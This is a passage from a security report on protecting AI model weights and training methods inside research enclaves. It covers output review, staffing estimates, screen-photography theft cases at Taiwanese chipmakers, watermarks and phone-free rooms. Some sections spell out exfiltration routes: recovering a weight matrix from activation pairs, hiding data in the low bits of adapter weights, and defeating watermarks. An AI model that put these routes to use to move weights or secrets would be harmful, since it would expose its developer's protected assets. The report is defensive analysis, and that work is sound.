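Step 4 follows the Turing Institute's rule of classifying outputs afresh, so the chart doesn't automatically inherit the sensitivity of the weights. A chart of a few average scores may be fine on a laptop, but the same chart labelled with training settings might reveal an insight that only her team should see. Arenas and colleagues want reviewers to have the script because it shows how the researcher got the results, and they doubt that anyone can properly audit a spreadsheet. In a weight enclave, the script may be more sensitive than the chart, so it should stay inside after the review.

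An investigation by UK Biobank (2026), a British study that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen without such a review. In 2024 UK Biobank marked the data files on its research platform as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their own results, which nobody checked. In April 2026 it discovered that participants' data were for sale on a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank believes the people responsible modified the data and then exported them. The hospitals concerned said that in two of the three cases, someone outside the approved project had used a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and could verify little independently.

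A weight enclave that blocked downloads of only the original checkpoint would have the same gap, because a short program can load the weights and save them under another name.

Adding the review later has disrupted work for UK Biobank's users. UK Biobank closed the platform in April, and its notice to researchers, *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads of results at first. UK Biobank extended every project by six months to compensate. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* advertises a session on 16 December 2026 that will cover what researchers can now take off the platform.

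### Why machine-learning outputs are hard to review

Reviewers of health data can start with a fairly simple test of whether each figure in a table or graph covers a minimum number of people. All 22 participants in the 2022 interview study required such a minimum. Seven set it at five, two set it at ten, and eight varied it by project. The test can still miss a disclosure when a researcher releases results for a group of 26 patients and later for the same group plus one. Each release passes, but the difference between them describes one person. No similar minimum exists for algorithmic insights, because a single well-chosen training setting may be valuable.

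The participants were much less sure what to do about AI models. Five of the 22 allowed researchers to export them, eight prohibited it and five would consider it in future. Nine said that algorithms, software and scripts were very hard to check, because someone could hide patient records in them. A model can also memorise records unintentionally. These answers describe how a mostly British group worked in or before 2022, and some policies have probably changed since.

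In a health environment, the reviewer mainly worries about what a model reveals about patients. In a weight enclave, the model itself is also secret, and several files that look much smaller or more harmless than the model can reveal parts of it. The sizes below are illustrative.

**Adapters.** An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a common kind of adapter stores two thin matrices of 8,192 by 16, which together have 0.4% as many numbers as the original. If the model has 320 such weight matrices, the adapter has about 84 million numbers and takes up 168 megabytes. Its dimensions reveal part of the model's design. A thief could also hide 21 megabytes of other data in the last two bits of each number, and the adapter would probably still work. That is more than three times the size estimated earlier for the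 two thousand pages in the Ding case.

**Activations.** These are the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. Many layers include a step that multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a weight matrix *W* to get a list of outputs *y*:

*y = Wx*

Someone with enough different pairs of *x* and *y* can solve for *W*. If *W* has 8,192 columns, they need at least 8,192 pairs, which the model produces when it reads about nine prompts of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The pairs take up about 268 megabytes, twice as much as the matrix itself. Rounding would make the answer less exact. A reviewer who checked only for weight files would miss that a file of these pairs contained the same information.

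**Logs.** A 50-megabyte training log has about 500,000 lines of 100 characters. A reviewer who reads 25 characters a second can read 225 lines in 15 minutes, which is less than 0.05% of the log. The unread lines could include training settings, file paths or an access token that a program printed by mistake.

Under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, RAND's example for SL3, exporting the adapter would take more than two weeks and exporting the activations about four. But RAND's other example, a personal quota of a gigabyte a month, would let a researcher export both files at once.

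SATRE 2.0, the current version, requires a documented process for controlling disclosure through outputs and people responsible for the checks. Operators must also have a written policy for outputs that nobody can check by hand, such as binary files and very large numeric files. The policy may be to refuse to release them.

Requests to export adapters or raw activations from a weight enclave should be refused by default. The researcher can usually analyse them inside and export a summary, such as the average activation in each layer. A program can extract the few values she needs from a log, such as the loss every thousand steps, so that a person can read everything that leaves.

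### How many reviewers it takes

If 200 researchers each make one request a fortnight, reviewers receive 100 requests a week. At 15 minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, or two-thirds of a full-time job.

That estimate may be much too low. UK Biobank says that nearly 5,000 researchers use its platform each month and that checking their results manually would take around 80 full-time staff. At that ratio, 200 researchers would need 3.2 staff, or about 120 hours of work a week. UK Biobank doesn't say how many requests or minutes per file it assumed, and its researchers' results files can be large. The interview study found that some projects exported results every day, and AI researchers seem likely to do the same.

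| Assumption for 200 researchers | Requests a week | Staff hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| One request a fortnight, 15 minutes each | 100 | 25 |
| The same, with two reviewers per request | 100 | 50 |
| In proportion to UK Biobank's estimate | Not stated | About 120 |
| One request every working day, 15 minutes each | 1,000 | 250 |

Even the lightest load, 100 requests a week, needs more than one trained reviewer. A full-time reviewer can handle 150 requests in a 37.5-hour week, so if she takes a week off without cover, she needs two weeks to clear the backlog while new requests keep arriving. Arenas and colleagues suggest a pool of volunteer referees from other projects, with programme managers to fill in. An AI company could use its own researchers in the same way, and they would recognise a valuable training method more readily than a security officer would. But each referee would see other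 teams' secrets, so the pool should be small for the most sensitive projects.

### Releasing small files automatically

If 60 of the 100 weekly requests are for single charts or tables under 100 kilobytes, releasing them automatically would save 15 of the 25 hours. Having a person check one in ten afterwards would reduce that saving by an hour and a half.

The weights would be fairly safe, because sixty 100-kilobyte files a week add up to 6 megabytes, and a year of them would hold only about 0.03% of a one-terabyte model. But the pages Ding took are also estimated at 6 megabytes, so that much text could leave in a week. A single file could hold 33 pages, and a spot check after release would come too late to keep them from leaving.

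A narrower rule would keep much of the saving. The system could automatically release only tables of up to 1,000 four-digit numbers, with a weekly limit per person, and researchers could draw their charts from the tables outside the enclave. Even if every digit were used to hide a message, such a table could hold only about 1,700 characters, or half a page. A table with no hidden message can still reveal an insight, such as which learning rate works best, so the project's lead should list in advance which measurements can be released this way.

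None of the participants in the 2022 study believed software could replace people in checking exports, and only two used automated tools for this. SATRE allows partly automated checks but describes fully automated checking as unlikely to be appropriate. UK Biobank, however, plans to have an automated system by early 2027.

UK Biobank already scans public code repositories for data that researchers have posted by accident. According to its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, a fast program first searches every past version of each file for patterns such as participants' ID numbers. AI agents then work out what the project does and whether it exposes real data, and people validate the findings. A weight enclave could run similar checks on code and notebooks before release, searching for access tokens and internal project names. Searching old versions matters because a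 secret deleted from a file may remain in the file's history. These checks would catch careless mistakes more reliably than leaked insights, because a training idea has no fixed pattern to search for.

### Signs that the process is failing

A growing queue is the easiest sign to spot. If reviewers can handle 100 requests a week and 110 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a week, and after ten weeks a new request waits a week. The company should track the longest waits as well as the average, because quick approvals of simple charts can keep the average low even when a paper draft has waited a month.

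Bundled requests can make the queue look shorter than it is. A researcher who expects to wait a week will put 40 files into one request in case she needs them, and a reviewer with 15 minutes has about 22 seconds for each file. Some operators in the interview study encouraged this by limiting the number of exports or charging more for frequent ones. One allowed student projects only two releases. An AI company would do better to count files and bytes as well as requests, and to process small requests quickly.

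Researchers may also give up on the release process and retype their results by hand, which is a breach. This shortens the queue, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. To check for this, someone could pick 20 figures from recent presentations outside the enclave and look for them in the release log. If several are missing, the company should find out how long those researchers would have had to wait, and do so before disciplining anyone.

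## Dealing with cameras pointed at the screen

A researcher who is tired of waiting for a release review can photograph her results instead of retyping them. A phone can capture anything she can read on a streamed desktop, in a terminal or in a browser. Software that blocks screenshots runs on the laptop or the remote machine and can't detect the phone. The photograph leaves no entry in the clipboard log or the release log, and her phone can convert it to text within seconds.

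Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name "observable screens" as one of the narrow channels through which algorithmic insights can leak. People used that channel in two recent cases at Taiwanese chipmakers. A chipmaker's process documents are much like algorithmic insights, since a few pages can save a competitor a lot of trial and error, but very unlike model weights, which nobody can read off a page.

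### The Nanya case

In August 2026, prosecutors in New Taipei indicted a former senior engineer at the memory chip maker Nanya Technology, surnamed Yeh, for secretly filming confidential information. The details below are the prosecutors' account, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026).

Yeh used WeChat to ask Chinese headhunters about well-paid jobs and resigned in February. Before leaving in April, he went into restricted offices three times, on days off or in the early morning, with an action camera hidden in a pile of snacks. He logged into the company's virtual hosting system, opened many documents about core manufacturing processes and filmed them. Prosecutors counted 32 image files containing trade secrets.

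Focus Taiwan reports that the Nanya engineer also downloaded the documents, but *南亞科工程師謀求中國高薪 攝影機藏零食堆「偷拍機密」被起訴* (趙, 2026), a report for the news site ETtoday, mentions only that he read them in bulk. Nanya's restrictions on copying were probably working, since it is hard to see why he needed a camera if he could have carried the files out.

The engineer was caught because he had left the camera's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks*. Nanya's security staff compared the locations of wireless devices with door records and company computer activity logs, and found a discrepancy. They then spent two weeks quietly checking attendance records and security footage, by 趙's account, and went to the prosecutors in May.

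Investigators searched Yeh's home on 15 June, ten weeks after his last visit on 5 April. He could have sent 32 images anywhere in that time. Prosecutors found no evidence that he had, and didn't charge him with disclosing secrets. He was indicted, and 趙 reports that he confessed, but neither is a court finding.

Nanya had caught an earlier engineer more easily. TIPLO's *Former Nanya engineer sentenced to 22 months in prison* describes how a routine audit of former employees' photocopying found an unusually high number of copies, which led to printouts about an older memory process. Unlike the photocopier, Yeh's camera kept no record that Nanya could see, and it might have gone unnoticed if its radios had been switched off.

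### The TSMC case

TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker, and its 2-nanometre process was its most advanced when this case began. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells equipment to chipmakers. He wanted his new employer to win more of TSMC's business, so he asked former colleagues there for help.

From August 2023, Chen repeatedly asked engineers who still worked at TSMC to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). In May 2025, one of these engineers, Ko Yi-ping, opened a file remotely at home and let Chen photograph it, according to Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*. 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a reposted article and so a weaker source, adds that they also met in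 restaurants.

The number of images is less certain. TechNode's *Three TSMC employees arrested for 2nm tech leak* (2025) put it at more than 700, but that was a press figure from the week after the arrests. 凤凰网 mentions ten or so secret documents. Both could be right, since one document can fill dozens of screens, but neither figure is reported as a court finding.

Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court found that Chen Li-ming had photographed, copied and passed on trade secrets to improve Tokyo Electron's bids, according to IMPO's *Former Worker at TSMC Supplier Sentenced to 10 Years*. The court gave its verdicts in April 2026, and on 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of the two men with the longest sentences. The outcomes below come from Newtalk's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

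| Defendant | Outcome | Status on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming, who took the photographs | 10 years in prison | Final |
| Chen Wei-chieh, TSMC engineer | 6 years | Final |
| Wu, TSMC engineer | 3 years | Final |
| Ko Yi-ping, TSMC engineer | 2 years | Final |
| Lu Yi-yin, Tokyo Electron employee who deleted image files | 10 months, suspended | Appeal pending |
| Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Three years' probation, with payments of NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state | Final |

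The Taipei Times (2026) reported that TSMC went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, after an internal investigation found irregularities. By then the photography had been going on for almost two years. In a separate trade-secret case, TSMC told the same court that it strictly controls remote connections from work computers. Such controls can limit which laptops connect and what they copy, but they can't detect who else is in the room.

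Chen Wei-chieh is the most worrying of the defendants for anyone running a weight enclave. He had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025 he logged in with an unwitting colleague's account and password, photographed what he found and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming. The first indictment, in August 2025, didn't include him. Prosecutors later found TSMC secrets on a Tokyo Electron hard drive, and according to TVBS they credited Chen Li-ming with naming Chen Wei-chieh as an accomplice. TSMC's own monitoring appears to have missed him.

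Somebody was caught in each of these cases, so a security team can't use them to estimate how often photography succeeds. They do show that people photograph screens at companies with strict rules, and that a virtual system or a managed laptop doesn't prevent it.

### How much a photograph holds

A screen of 60 lines with 80 characters each holds 4,800 characters, or about 4.8 kilobytes. The figures in the table are based on full screens and one photograph every five seconds, which leaves time to scroll. For weights and adapters, they count each character as one byte, which is generous to the photographer.

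| What the thief wants | Size | Photographs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3,000-line training script | Up to 240 KB | 50 | 4 minutes |
| A small library of code | 2 MB | About 400 | 35 minutes |
| The pages in the Ding case, as estimated earlier | 6 MB | 1,250 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| The example adapter from the file-transfer rules | 168 MB | 35,000 | 49 hours |
| One terabyte of weights | 1 TB | About 200 million | 33 years without a break |

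Two megabytes can hold a great deal of valuable code, and photographing that much text takes only 35 minutes. If the press figure of 700 photographs in the TSMC case is right and each showed a full screen of text, they held about 3.4 megabytes.

The weights are too large to steal by photographing ordinary text on the screen. Machine-readable encodings raise the capture rate well above these figures, so copying the weights could take less than 33 years.

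Banning cameras doesn't eliminate the risk either. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors indicted former Samsung employees and others over memory-chip technology worth more than a billion dollars. Diep Anh (2025) reports in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* that one of them had copied out 600 production steps by hand. If each step took 100 characters and he wrote two characters a second, he would have needed a little over eight hours. That is slower than using a phone camera, but practical for someone who has a few months.

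### What each countermeasure can do

Some measures prevent people from photographing the screen, some discourage them, and others help identify who took a photograph. Vendors don't always make clear which kind they are selling.

| Measure | Does it prevent photographs? | Does it deter them? | Does it trace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | No | Yes | If the mark survives and the company obtains the picture |
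| Hidden watermark | No | Only if staff know about it | On the same conditions |
| Webcam monitoring | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Privacy filter | Only from the side | Slightly | No |
| Approved fixed location | Only those taken elsewhere | Somewhat | No |
| Phone-free room | Yes, if the searches work | Yes | With wireless sensors, sometimes |

### Watermarks

A visible watermark faintly overlays the desktop with details such as the user's name and the time. Microsoft's virtual desktops, for example, can cover the screen with QR codes that identify the connection. The mark is easy to add and reminds the researcher that a photograph could be traced back to her. That may well be enough to stop somebody from sending a colleague a quick picture of an error message.

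An on-screen watermark is much weaker against a thief, who can crop the photograph, paint over the mark, or have a program transcribe the text without the watermark and then delete the photograph.

Hidden watermarks are harder to remove because the thief can't see them. *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2020) trained neural networks to hide a 100-bit code in a picture and read it back from a photograph of that picture. The networks recovered an average of 98.7% of the bits across 1,890 photographs of prints and screens. Error correction leaves 56 usable bits. A company could use 29 of them for a timestamp, which is enough to number every second for 17 years, and the other 27 to identify the user and the machine.

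That recovery rate would probably be lower in a weight enclave. The test used ordinary pictures, whose texture helps hide a watermark, while a code editor is mostly flat background, where small changes are easier to see. A thief who photographs only the ten lines that matter also captures only part of the watermark. A company should test any hidden watermark by photographing its own editors at an angle with a cheap phone before relying on it.

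The desktop's image compression also makes hidden marks difficult to use, because it discards the kind of faint detail they consist of. Adding the mark on the laptop, after the image is decoded, would avoid this, but a researcher who controls the laptop could then remove the mark.

Even a perfect watermark is useful only if the company obtains the photograph. In the TSMC case, investigators recovered images, some from Tokyo Electron's drive. Lu had deleted others, but Newtalk reports that the deleted records reappeared for unknown reasons and that she then told her employer. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to hand over its images or report having them, so tracing is close to worthless against the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to address.

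The watermark could also point to the wrong person. If Chen Wei-chieh's photographs had carried a watermark with the account name, it would have shown the name of the colleague whose login he borrowed. The watermark should therefore also identify the machine and the session, so that investigators can compare it with door records and find out who was at the machine.

### Privacy filters and the visual-hacking experiment

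A privacy filter is a sheet over the screen that darkens it for anyone looking from the side. It keeps the person sitting next to a researcher on a train from reading her screen. It doesn't stop her from photographing the screen with her phone or showing it to a guest.

The evidence that bystanders often don't intervene comes largely from an experiment that RAND cites, the Ponemon Institute's *Global Visual Hacking Experiment* (2016). An investigator posed as a temporary worker at 46 companies in eight countries. In full view of the staff, the investigator walked around looking for exposed information, took papers marked confidential off desks and photographed screens with a phone. The investigator obtained sensitive information in 91% of 157 trials, about half of it from screens. Nobody intervened in roughly two-thirds of the trials.

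3M, which sells privacy filters, sponsored the experiment. The results could still be accurate, but the design made a high success rate likely. The companies had let the investigator in, and a trial counted as a success if the investigator obtained anything sensitive, on paper or on a screen. The companies had also volunteered, so they may not be typical. The 157 results aren't independent, because there were more than three trials per company on average.

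The most transferable finding for an AI developer is that office workers who saw a stranger photographing screens mostly let it happen. A company that relies on staff to challenge each other needs to tell them so explicitly, and probably to have them practice. The experiment provides no evidence about people who photograph their own screens at home, which is the harder problem for a virtual desktop.

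### Watching people through their webcams

Some monitoring programs use the laptop's webcam to look for a raised phone or a second face, and blank the screen or send an alert if they detect one. This might have helped in Ko's living room, where a second person was leaning in to take a picture. But a webcam at the top of the screen would miss a small camera on a shelf behind the researcher or one clipped to the edge of the monitor.

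False alarms are likely to be a bigger problem than hidden cameras. Suppose 200 researchers work from home for eight hours a day, the program checks one image of each researcher every five seconds, and it wrongly reports a phone in one image out of 10,000. It would check about 1.15 million images a day and raise 115 false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take nearly ten hours of staff time a day, and in most weeks there would be no real theft to detect.

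The privacy objection is serious. The camera films a home, including children, partners and flatmates who never signed a contract with the company. A researcher's consent means little if she would lose her job by refusing. The images also have to be sent somewhere for review, and a store of video from the homes of people with access to model weights would help an intelligence service find somebody to blackmail. Processing the images on the laptop and sending only alerts reduces this risk, but somebody still has to look at a picture to judge whether an alert is real.

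Monitoring can also be unfair to disabled staff. A researcher with low vision may hold up a phone as a magnifier. Another may often look away from the screen, move in ways that a detector flags as suspicious, or have an assistant beside her. Each would set off more alarms than her colleagues and would have to explain a medical condition to a security team to make the alarms stop. Even gentler measures can cause problems, since a privacy filter dims the screen and a watermark across the text makes it harder to read for people who already struggle with small print.

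Webcam monitoring does not seem worthwhile for most work on a weight enclave. It stops careless people, but a visible watermark would also deter them and would damage trust much less. If the material is so sensitive that the company feels it has to watch researchers' faces, it should ask them to work in an office.

### Approved places and phone-free rooms

RAND's level-4 rule for insights limits remote work to approved fixed locations. It would have prohibited viewing TSMC's secrets at a restaurant table, but would have allowed work from Ko's home if TSMC had approved it. A fixed location keeps strangers and hotel cameras away from the screen, but does little to stop the resident, or anyone the resident invites in, from photographing it.

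An approved location works better if the company controls the room. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to involve isolated compartmented facilities, shielded so that equipment doesn't leak readable signals, along with government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They warn that these measures are likely to reshape how an organisation operates, and that some may not be achievable without government help.

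Wiltshire (2024), in *Developing canonical 'safe researcher' training materials for trusted research environments*, describes a shift among operators of secure data environments from physical safe havens to remote desktops. Remote desktops offer fewer physical controls, so training has to fill part of the gap. This is reasonable for survey data, where the main worry is a careless academic. It works poorly for an AI developer whose staff might receive a large offer from a competitor, because training does little to stop someone who has decided to steal.

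Taiwan's courts chose the physical option when they had to protect secrets themselves. In another TSMC trade-secret case, 智慧財產及商業法院's *刑事裁定 115年度刑營聲字第5號* (2026) allowed the defendant and his lawyer to examine certain files only in the court's own rooms and on its own equipment. They may not photograph the files or copy them out by hand. The ban on handwritten copies matters because a phone ban alone would not prevent the alleged Samsung method.

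The SL5 draft bans cameras in its secure zones, which Thiergart and colleagues call Red Zones. These zones include the hardened rooms from which staff reach the protected network. Their entrances have double doors that admit one person at a time. Staff need the highest of five clearance levels to be there without an escort, and they work under a two-person rule. The parts of the underlying government building standard that apply depend on whether the company is worried only about the theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage and the theft of algorithms.

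A phone-free room is the only measure in the table that comes close to preventing photographs, but it can fail. In the Nanya case, Yeh carried his camera through a security gate. A company has to search lunches and bags as well as pockets, and it has to do so every day, even at two in the morning when the guard knows everyone by name. Requiring a second person to be present for entry outside normal hours would have made all three of Yeh's visits harder.

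The two-person rule assumes that the second person will object, but in the TSMC case Wu and Ko cooperated with the man holding the phone. The rule works best if the researcher can't choose her partner and partners change often enough that an agreement between two of them isn't much use.

Wireless sensors are a helpful addition, because they caught Yeh when the gate had not. They suit a room where nobody should be transmitting. In a block of flats they would pick up neighbours' phones and televisions, so a company can't use them to watch people at home. They also miss a camera with its radios off.

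Phone-free rooms create practical problems that a company should solve before it opens one:

- Many people receive their second login factor on a phone. They will need a hardware key or a code generator that stays in the room.
- Hearing aids and glucose monitors often use Bluetooth, and some depend on a phone. Staff who need them should be able to register an approved device privately, in advance, and the sensors should recognise it.
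- Parents and carers have to be reachable. A landline and somebody to answer it cost very little.
- Researchers will want to take notes. Numbered paper notebooks that stay in the room would do, or a notes program on the virtual desktop.

### Showing less on the screen

A camera can capture only what the researcher's account can display, and none of these measures changes that. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people can see all of it, as the central principle for protecting insights. If a company has 20 megabytes of valuable code and each researcher can open only the two megabytes her team uses, a thief needs ten accomplices or ten stolen logins to photograph all of it.

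In the TSMC case, Chen Wei-chieh used a colleague's password for over a year. Requiring a hardware key that the colleague carried would probably have stopped him on the first day. The fresh confirmation suggested earlier for loading checkpoints might also have exposed him, because the colleague would have wondered why the request had appeared.

Logs of what people open can reveal photography indirectly. Somebody who pages through 400 screens at a steady five seconds each isn't reading them, and a virtual desktop can record that pattern because all the scrolling happens on the remote machine. A new employee getting to know the code might produce a similar pattern, so investigators should talk to the person before accusing them. A patient thief can stay below any sensible alert threshold by taking ten pictures a day, which adds up to 400 in eight working weeks.

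A company at SL3 or below can reasonably rely on a visible watermark, narrow file permissions and logs of unusual file access, and let researchers work from home on material whose loss it could survive. The most valuable training methods should be readable only in an office, and at SL4 and above only in a room without phones. A chat program inside the enclave would also help, since most photographs of a locked-down desktop are probably taken to share something like an error message.

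## Granting exceptions and measuring how often rules are relaxed

A researcher who wants to send an error message to somebody outside the enclave can ask the company to let her copy it instead of photographing it. If the company agrees, it grants an exception, a recorded permission for a named person or project to do something the standard rule blocks.

No AI laboratory or trusted research environment seems to have published how often it grants exceptions. CSC and NHS England publish their rules and announce changes to them, but not how many users they have excused from a rule. Ritchie (2024), in *Home and remote access*, reviewed how British data facilities let researchers work from home, partly through interviews with the facilities in 2022, and gives no rate either. Published sources therefore show which rules some operators have loosened, and sometimes why, but not what share of researchers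 have exceptions.

### Four kinds of relaxation

A count of exceptions would also miss most of the ways in which a rule can loosen.

| Kind | Who decides | Example | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed standard rule | The operator, for everyone | All users may now paste text in | A release note, if someone writes one |
| Lower security tier | Whoever classifies the material | A small model moves out of the weight enclave | The classification decision |
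| Individual exception | A named approver | One researcher may copy text out for two weeks | An entry in a register |
| Unapproved workaround | The researcher | She retypes her results at home | Usually none |

Suppose a company grants 40 exceptions a month, and 30 of them let somebody paste code into the virtual desktop. If the company then lets everyone paste text in, the count falls to ten, although more people can paste than before. The count would also fall if researchers stopped asking for exceptions and used their phones instead. A manager who watched only the count would think security had improved in both cases.

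The number of exceptions also depends on the default. Ritchie proposes that home working should be the default in Britain, and that a data provider who wants a stricter setting should have to justify it with evidence. Under that policy, a researcher confined to a secure room would count as an exception and one working at home no longer would, even if neither had changed where they work.

Moving material to a lower tier relaxes many controls at once. In Arenas and colleagues' scheme, a project that drops from Tier 3 to Tier 2 gains the full library of software packages and access from unmanaged laptops, and no longer has to follow physical security rules. They consider this the most significant step in the model, for both productivity and risk. The project's lead, the data provider and an independent referee have to agree on the tier. If the project goes ahead without agreement, the highest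 tier that any of them proposed applies. An AI developer should be at least as careful about lowering a tier, because doing so opens several channels for a whole team, while an exception can be limited to one channel for one person.

### What CSC and NHS England changed

CSC's undated guide *Working with your virtual desktop* states that pasting from users' own computers is "entirely disabled for security reasons". This wording probably predates 7 March 2024, when CSC opened the clipboard for inbound text, according to the change log in its *Data management*. CSC said the change was meant to make it easy to transfer text, and described the clipboard as a secure one-way intermediary. The announcement included no risk assessment and did not state how many users had wanted the change.

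The change reduced protection less than the two guides suggest. Under the old rule, researchers could already bring in a script by uploading it to CSC's encrypted storage and copying it across with a transfer program, so pasting mainly saved them those steps.

CSC has since made exporting easier as well. In version 3 of the service, described in CSC's *SD Desktop*, a user can export several files and folders in one operation, and the program encrypts them automatically. Users also no longer need to enter a username and password, which they had to type by hand in the older version because CSC had disabled pasting there.

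A bigger relaxation came from a change in Finnish law. For projects that reuse health and social records, CSC used to send results to Findata, the authority responsible for such data, to check before export. Since 1 May 2026, researchers have had to assess the risk themselves and notify Findata of everything they intend to export. Findata may ask to see results that carry a high risk of identifying someone. Self-assessment would be a poor model for a weight enclave, because an AI researcher who wants a chart for tomorrow's meeting would have to judge how much it would help a competitor, which is harder than checking whether a table of health data identifies anyone.

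NHS England has also been loosening its limits. Its February 2025 guidance on pasting small amounts of code mentioned plans to allow larger imports, and its *Secure Data Environment roadmap*, updated in April 2026, scheduled a code import feature for the second half of 2026. In August 2025, NHS England raised the size limit for imported reference data to 2 GB and stopped limiting output requests to 1,000 rows and 30 columns. A table at the old limit had 30,000 cells, already a lot for a person to check. NHS England still checks outputs, so removing the limit probably moved some of the burden from researchers to checkers.

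### From safe rooms to home working

The longest-running relaxation concerns where researchers can work. They once had to visit safe rooms to use confidential data. Wiltshire lists the controls there as locked doors with restricted entry, no personal devices and no handwritten notes. Wiltshire, Lichtwardt and Bishop (2024) report in *Building human networks to drive forward innovations in international data access* that by 2011, data services were already moving towards remote desktops and systems that run code on a researcher's behalf. They mention that travelling to distant sites was costly and that researchers had to make do with short visits.

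Operators rely on training, contracts and data use agreements to make up for the lost controls. Wiltshire reports that people who run secure environments see better attitudes and safer outputs after training, but knows of no formal research on whether the British training materials work.

During the pandemic, every facility in Ritchie's review that offered remote access began to allow home working, and all of them still allowed it in August 2024. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) closed its safe room and asked researchers' employers for extra commitments to balance the added risk of people working in unsuitable places. But the facilities that changed their policies don't appear to have set out explicitly how the new risks and controls balanced. The ONS had explained its position informally several times but had not put it in a risk review.

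Ritchie found large gains in productivity and no reported risks to confidentiality. The second finding is limited because there was also no evidence on how well researchers followed the rules about location, and a facility that can't observe people working at home is unlikely to learn that someone photographed a screen there. The finding offers even less reassurance to an AI developer, since competitors and states may pay for what is on the screen, and one of the TSMC engineers let a former colleague photograph files in his own home.

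### Whether strict rules cause workarounds

Arenas and colleagues argue that treating data as more sensitive than it is puts the data at greater risk. Researchers who repeatedly face controls that seem pointless develop "security fatigue" and start to regard all controls as obstacles. Some then copy the data to their own machines, and others avoid the secure system. Arenas and colleagues even consider an institution morally responsible for breaches by researchers who chose not to use its secure system when policy required it.

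They draw opposite conclusions from the fear of workarounds in two places. For the clipboard at Tier 2, they recommend a written ban on copying out, which users accept when they sign up, while the software still allows it. For SSH at the same tier, they reject a written ban because well-meaning colleagues would be too tempted to break it. Their own system also blocked the clipboard from Tier 2, so it was stricter than their recommendation. The fear of workarounds can therefore justify either loosening a rule or enforcing it in software, depending on how tempting the workaround is.

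The argument has two empirical steps. Strict controls have to frustrate researchers, and frustrated researchers have to break rules more often.

In *Trusted Research Environment Survey 2024* (Welpton, 2025), users found that, once they had access, importing files and releasing outputs were the most unclear and bureaucratic part of the work. Many thought getting access took more than a year. Over 80% found the training valuable and most found the environments easy to navigate, so users weren't hostile to security in general.

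The user research behind SATRE supports the same conclusion. *Trusted Research Environment users* (2023) recommends ways to make these environments easier to use, and SATRE adopted the recommendations as a principle. Under that principle, SATRE's *Architectural Principles* warns that overly strict rules on tools and software may make an environment unusable for some people. *SATRE*, by Cole, Sood and colleagues, describes a survey of 105 people from about 60 organisations, along with 14 online discussions. The survey was designed to inform a specification and does not estimate how many people break rules.

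The closest thing to evidence for the second step concerns screen sharing. Ritchie found that facilities which gave researchers a virtual desktop let approved colleagues share screens, but none had a formal policy on it. Facilities expected researchers to share screens even under a ban, because it saved so much time, and they saw little sense in banning something they couldn't monitor. Ritchie calls the result "don't ask, don't tell". This shows that operators' expectation of workarounds shaped what they allowed, but not how many researchers would have broken a ban.

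An AI company could run the missing test itself by opening the inbound clipboard for half its teams for two months, keeping it closed for the rest, and comparing how often each group retypes results or keeps protected code on a laptop. Anonymous surveys and spot checks would give rough numbers, and with only a dozen teams, a small difference could easily be due to chance. CSC could have done something similar in March 2024 by surveying its users before and after the change.

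Even if the argument is right, it applies only to people who mean well. An academic who dislikes a secure environment can choose another project. A company researcher has less choice but may be able to copy weights to a more convenient server, which RAND already worries about. Easier pasting might prevent that, but it wouldn't deter someone who is selling photographs of the screen.

### Whether conveniences become permanent

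Security staff can reasonably reply that people rarely give up a convenience once they have it. Home access to British data is the clearest example. The arrangements for the ONS and two other services were still strictly temporary in 2024, years after the emergency that prompted them, and only the Scottish Government had said it intended to return to safe rooms.

Software can preserve old permissions without anyone deciding to keep them. Cloudflare (2026) introduced separate clipboard controls for copying into and out of its browser-based remote desktops. New policies block both directions by default, but applications that already existed keep the clipboard on so that the update doesn't break anything. An administrator who knew only the new default could wrongly think the clipboard was blocked on an older desktop.

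Other procedures also come to depend on a relaxed rule. CSC now tells users with older desktops to turn on the inbound clipboard as part of repairing the program that exports data. If CSC closed the clipboard again, it would have to rewrite those instructions.

Ritchie has also noticed that data owners quickly get used to a new norm, and sees this as a reason to make open access the default. A security officer could see it as a warning, because people would get used to a bad norm just as quickly.

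A relaxation can last a long time without being a mistake. Home working continued partly because it helped, and it reduced the number of outputs that researchers asked to release. Operators can also reverse course, as UK Biobank did when it closed its platform, though only after participants' data had appeared for sale. It is more worrying that temporary access in Britain continued without a written decision to continue it. An expiry date fixes that fairly easily, because access ends unless somebody renews it.

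### An exception procedure

Arenas and colleagues describe a useful model for the rare cases when sensitive data has to go back to the organisation that supplied it. That organisation's representative and a programme manager both authorise the transfer in a system that records their decision. They specify beforehand which network addresses may collect the data and for how long. The system then opens a temporary storage area for that one transfer.

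The same approach would work for clipboard restrictions. Suppose a training job keeps crashing inside a chip supplier's software, and the supplier's engineer isn't allowed into the enclave. The researcher asks permission to copy error messages out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Her team's lead, who answers for how she uses it |
| Reason | The supplier needs the exact error text to find the fault |
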